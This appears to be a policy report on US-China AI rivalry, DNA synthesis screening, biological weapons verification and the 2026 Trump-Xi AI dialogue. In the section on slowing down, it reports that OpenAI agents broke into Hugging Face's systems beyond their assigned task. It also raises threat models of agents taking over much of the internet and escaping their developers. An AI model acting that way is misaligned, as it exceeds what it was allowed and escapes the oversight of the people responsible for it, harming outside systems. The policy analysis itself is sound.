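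Fear of Chinese hackers made the threat seem urgent, but concern about the lead over China delayed the order's signing and was one of the reasons given for shortening the review period. The order's weakness also helps to explain its speed, because officials writing a voluntary programme don't have to decide exactly whom it covers or how to punish those who ignore it. The DNA policy took much longer, but institutions that break it can lose their funding.

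Concern about cyber threats has since helped draw attention to biosecurity. In the summer, OpenAI gave the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risks. In August, Politico reported that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Officials seem to have become more willing to listen to AI companies' warnings about biological risks after seeing a warning about cyber threats come true.

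### Loss of control

Biden's AI order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results, and its definition covered models that could help people make biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Trump revoked the order. The June 2026 order brought back only part of the requirement and made it voluntary. The new classified test measures hacking, so a model that deceived the people supervising it but was mediocre at breaking into networks would not qualify.

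Research into controlling AI models, which the AI Action Plan proposed, is easy to support in a race because militaries want systems that follow orders. A slowdown is harder to support, as Trump showed in September when he refused a coordinated one.

Rivalry seems to block a safeguard mainly when the safeguard would slow AI developers down. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory DNA screening, as did leaders of companies that make DNA (*FAI's In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping (2026)*). The AI companies were asking the government to regulate another industry's product. Their support is useful and may be sincere, but it doesn't show that they would accept equally strict rules for their own models.

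### How Britain and China approach the same threats

Britain bases its biological security policy mainly on the danger of disease. In the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, ministers cited COVID-19 and the National Risk Register, an official list of the worst emergencies the country might face. A Conservative government published the strategy itself in 2023, and its Labour successor kept reporting on it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, puts the investment behind the strategy at £1.5 billion a year.

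In his newsletter article *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, the American analyst Mauroni judges the British strategy better than the American ones of 2018 and 2022. He adds that the US government is remarkably bad at reporting whether it has done what its strategies promised. Regular progress reports make it harder for ministers to let a policy lapse unnoticed, whatever their reason for adopting it.

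Britain also has commercial ambitions. The earlier UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* aimed to make Britain a world leader in responsible innovation by 2030, and warned against stifling growth. Britain's strategy is based on disease, but its DNA screening is now less strict than that of the United States because its 2024 guidance for suppliers is voluntary. The European Union may soon be stricter than either. It is considering compulsory screening for every business that sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, and expects to adopt the law in 2027.

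China made biosecurity part of its national security policy after a gene-editing scandal and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Legislators were working on a biosecurity law after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped to create gene-edited babies. Xi Jinping called for faster progress on the law in February 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and it took effect in April 2021. It covers infectious disease, laboratory safety, biotechnology research and biological weapons, and bars foreign organisations from collecting Chinese people's genetic material in China or sending it abroad.

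China has compulsory rules for public AI chatbots, mostly about content, but its guidance on more extreme dangers is voluntary. In a safety framework published in 2024 and updated in 2025, a Chinese standards committee warns that AI could escape human control or help people make biological weapons. But Mehta and Hopkins report that China has no national policy on DNA screening, although two large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, follow the industry's voluntary standard.

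Each rival has passed a law to keep the other from getting its citizens' genetic data, but neither requires every DNA supplier to check what it sells. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

### COVID-19, company warnings and incidents

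Concern about synthetic DNA is much older than the AI race. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace it to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from chemicals. They describe the measures that followed as a series of reactions to events such as one in 2006, when someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't checked the order properly.

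Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, but 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Their count includes letters and reports, so it is a better measure of attention than of protection. Fourteen of the 18 came before Trump returned to office. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the increase to COVID-19, worries about AI, support from industry, several incidents, and American intelligence findings that other countries have active biological weapons programmes. They do not list competition for the lead in AI as a cause.

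COVID-19 made epidemics a national security subject in Britain, China and the United States, but it also turned many Republicans against the American institutions that prepare for them. The high-risk research policy of July 2026 also came out of the pandemic. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that it restricts experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, along with some research abroad. The policy judges experiments by their possible consequences instead of relying on a list of known pathogens, which should make it more useful against designs that have never existed in nature. It also deals with AI, as indicated by the title of Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

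China matters to that policy mainly as the suspected source of an accident. The Trump administration believes COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and the May 2025 order behind the policy gave China as an example of a country where the United States should stop funding such experiments. This concern about safety abroad would remain even if China had no AI industry.

Company warnings explain the timing of some measures better than others. The June 2026 letter can't have started the DNA screening policy, which Trump had ordered 13 months earlier, but it may have helped get the policy finished. OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to a summit on biological defence in July 2025, with no obvious result for nearly a year. The 2026 hacking demonstrations seem to have had more influence than anything the companies had said about biology.

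Rivalry also affects which incidents officials remember. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes Chinese students bringing biological material into the United States, and unlicensed laboratories that officials found by accident. It also mentions that the US Defense Department shipped live anthrax bacteria to laboratories for years. The discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas run by Chinese nationals led to calls for tighter security, especially for Chinese DNA suppliers. The laboratory would have been just as dangerous if Americans had run it, but it would probably have received less attention in Congress.

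Rivalry was essential to the BIOSECURE Act and the Treasury's proposal. It has also brought DNA screening some useful supporters, but concern about disease, terrorism and AI would probably have been enough to produce the November policy, since Biden's administration had already written a weaker version for those reasons. Rivalry has done the clearest harm to rules that might slow AI companies. The evidence that it draws staff and money away from biodefence is much weaker, because domestic politics better explains the cuts.

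The next Congress could make it easier to judge whether rivalry raises or crowds out attention to biological threats. If Cotton and Klobuchar get compulsory screening into the annual defence bill, as supporters of the BIOSECURE Act did with their measure, rivalry may finally have helped to pass a safeguard that applies to everyone. If Congress adds more restrictions on Chinese biotechnology but leaves screening out again, it will be harder to explain the omission by the lack of a suitable bill.

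## Whether the rivals can agree on limits

China and the United States could each gain from the other's screening of DNA orders, even if neither trusted the other. If a Chinese supplier refuses to sell pathogen DNA to a terrorist, Americans are safer and China loses only a sale. The Chinese government would also gain little by secretly breaking a promise to screen orders, because an epidemic that began in Chicago could reach Shanghai.

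Limits on military AI are hard to agree on. Suppose the United States and China both promised not to build software that chooses targets, and China secretly carried on. China would gain an advantage because the United States had kept its word. Each government would therefore want proof that the other was complying, which would be difficult to get because software is easy to hide.

A shared threat doesn't guarantee cooperation. Each country may leave the expense to others, and terrorists can look for the most careless supplier in the world. But governments find it easier to agree when nobody has to give up a weapon. In April 2004 the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto, voted unanimously to require every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. Many governments have been slow to carry out the resolution, but it shows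 that rivals can agree about a common enemy. They have found it much harder to enforce limits on their own biological weapons.

### The ban that the Soviet Union broke

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans members from developing, making or stockpiling biological agents or toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Members may still work on vaccines and other defences, which often involves growing the same organisms. The treaty provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

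The Soviet government expanded its weapons programme after signing. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but they had no right to visit the plant and couldn't prove it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the plant.

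Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no programme there. Earlier visits might not have stopped the Soviet programme, but they would have weakened one of the arguments for it.

Later attempts to add inspections failed. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories and the arrangement collapsed within a few years. Treaty members then spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. The Bush administration rejected it in 2001, even though the United States had suffered from the lack of inspections. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while learning the secrets of drug companies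 and biodefence laboratories.

For AI, the Soviet case is a strong warning against relying on a promise that nobody can check, but weaker evidence that no agreement could work. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons. Neither government regards advanced AI as similarly dispensable, which makes a ban less likely. But a large AI project is easier to find than a biological weapons programme, because the biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city, while a laboratory can grow anthrax in equipment that also makes vaccines.

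Inspectors would also need to know how much undetected cheating an agreement could survive. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used its secret weapons in a war with the West, and they didn't save it from collapse. If Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead in AI could be decisive, inspections would have to be almost perfect. If a short lead matters less, an agreement could make both sides safer despite some cheating.

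The table compares some limits that the two countries have discussed or might discuss.

| Limit | What a country could gain by secretly breaking it | What its rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Very little, apart from lower costs | Whether suppliers refuse disguised test orders |
| Warning each other about AI accidents | Avoiding embarrassment and hiding what its systems can do | Whether a warning came for accidents it discovered independently |
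| Human control of nuclear weapons | Faster retaliation | Almost nothing, because launch procedures are secret |
| Human control of other major attacks | Faster attacks | Very little, because software can change after an inspection |
| A cap on the largest AI training runs | Possibly a decisive lead | Chips, buildings and electricity, but not easily what the chips are doing |

Fear of being cheated matters least for the first limit and most for the last. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is hard to check, but governments have a selfish reason to keep it, since no leader wants a computer to start a war by mistake.

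### An AI monitor for the treaty

President Trump proposed a technical answer to the inspection problem on 23 September 2025. He told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He didn't explain what information the system would use or who would run it.

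Software could combine satellite images, equipment purchases, shipping records and scientific papers to flag laboratories whose behaviour looks odd. It could cover far more sites than human analysts could. But illegal programmes are rare, so even an accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the world had 10,000 relevant laboratories and 10 were working on weapons. A system that caught 90% of those 10 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag nine real programmes and about 100 innocent laboratories. Somebody would still have to visit all of them, and the treaty gives nobody the right to do so.

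Russia or China would also have little reason to trust an accusation based on an American model trained on data that American agencies had chosen. An international body could run the system, but its members would have to agree on the data and on what happens after an alarm. The earlier inspection plan failed over much the same questions.

The proposal doesn't seem to have become a prominent part of American talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the two countries' AI dialogue in a November 2026 speech, and the aims reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) didn't include monitoring the treaty. That is weak evidence about the proposal's progress, because the diplomats who handle the treaty work separately in Geneva. They have been discussing verification again since 2022, when members set up a working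 group to strengthen the treaty, and the next full review conference is due by 2027.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting. It is the clearest and narrowest promise the two governments have made about military AI. They set out no way to verify it, and it doesn't cover AI that advises a leader on whether to launch.

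Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. Their May summit in Beijing led to a Board of Trade, through which the two countries would negotiate tariff cuts. Officials then held what China's Commerce Ministry called the first dialogue on AI within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

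AI was more prominent at the Washington summit that began on 24 September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said China had agreed to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

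The Trump-Xi summit placed no limits on what either country could build. It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Sarah Kreps had argued in 2025 that a faster and more visible race might be safer. In 2026 she told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but won't take aggressive action together because they value AI too highly as a means of competing.

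Four days after the summit began, China's Foreign Ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China would have more allies at the United Nations than in a private meeting with Americans. Trump has little interest in that route. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

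On 10 November, nine days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. He also said they would be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But a week later, public statements hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials had yet to settle the details.

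Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session they had planned for that month. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the main reported result on AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it wasn't in any written statement released after the talks.

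Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that it covered "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A system that shoots down incoming drones without human approval would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Even the first might allow Ukraine's AI-guided drones, since a pilot chooses the target.

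Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A rule that a person must approve an attack also achieves little if that person has only three seconds to decide. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions. He said commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He added that nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

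### The September argument over slowing down

The most ambitious proposal for limits in 2026 came from a company. On 12 September, twelve days before the Washington summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities to give testing and research on control time to catch up.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives Amodei's two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an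 extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
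3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

He was least hopeful about the third step. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him calling a global agreement on pace "unlikely" and saying democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He therefore wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chip-making machines.

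Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Elon Musk also agreed, and that 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to pace development. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed "deliberate pacing", according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. These executives supported a slowdown even though it could cost their companies money. But the investor Michael Burry pointed out that it could also protect the leading labs from competitors who were catching up.

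Trump rejected the idea on 13 September, citing the American lead over China. He accepted that some guardrails were possible, but dismissed the people raising the dangers as "negative forces" warning of things that wouldn't happen. A better way of checking Chinese compliance would address his worry about the lead, but wouldn't persuade him that the danger was real.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, since they were setting the pace. In The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he also says that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement and that the companies shouldn't demand regulation in return for being careful. His challenge is partly fair, because a company that thinks its next model is too dangerous can delay it without anyone's permission. But the delay wouldn't stop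 another company from releasing something just as dangerous.

The Pentagon was no more receptive. Constantin reports that one of its top officials dismissed a viral warning from an Anthropic researcher. In January, Hegseth had already written that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He was objecting to the call to hold China back. The ministry is often counted among those who refused, but the quoted reply didn't say whether China would slow down under an equal agreement. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The head of China's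 Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks, which suggests that opposition to Amodei's terms doesn't reflect indifference to the danger.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how cooperation on safety would look to Beijing if Washington also restricted China's access to the chips needed for the most advanced AI. The details of a slowdown could make this problem better or worse. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries agree to develop AI at half their present speed. China would then need a year to reach the level of today's American models, so the agreement would prolong the American lead. If both countries instead agreed to stop at a fixed level of capability, China could catch up while the United States waited. The United States therefore has reason to prefer the first agreement and China the second, and each would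 reject the other's choice.

Amodei's terms would be even harder for China to accept, because he wanted the lead to grow. He could reply that a wider lead would give China a reason to bargain. But a government that expects to fall further behind may instead invest in escaping the chip controls, as China has been doing.

In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and describes what Anthropic had done voluntarily. These measures don't depend on China, although Trump and Sacks would probably still object to the legislation.

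### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China and the United States. Burnham wants to use the presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

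Independent checks would go beyond anything Trump and Xi have announced. They are also the part the United States is most likely to resist, given what Trump said about globalist regulation. The G20 works by consensus and can't force its members to keep their promises, so Britain may have to choose between a compact with real checks and one that both powers will sign.

### What the incident channel could achieve

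Optimists can point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. The hotline probably didn't cause the treaty, because the crisis had given each government a reason to want the other to show restraint. They made progress by starting with what they could verify. The treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections.

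A similar approach to AI would begin with incidents that cross borders, such as an AI agent that escapes from its developer and attacks foreign computers. Both governments would want to know quickly that it was an accident. Analysts quoted by CBS News thought the September summit's working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, even though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Sceptics can reply that the channel doesn't require either side to delay a model, open a data centre to inspection or give up a weapon. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, but that was easier to say because the understanding doesn't restrict the competition. A channel is also no use if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence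 minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The sceptics are right that the channel doesn't limit AI, and there is little sign so far that it is leading to limits, but it could still be useful as a warning system. If a Chinese company's agents attacked an American power grid by accident, a prompt and believable explanation could prevent retaliation. But the explanation would also reveal that the company had lost control of a system capable of such an attack, so the Chinese government might be reluctant to use the channel when it most needed to.

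Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could make the channel more credible by naming the officials who will staff it, defining what counts as a serious incident and holding a practice alert. Neither country would have to slow down to take these steps. Putting the Shenzhen understanding in writing would also show whether it covers all military decisions or only major ones.
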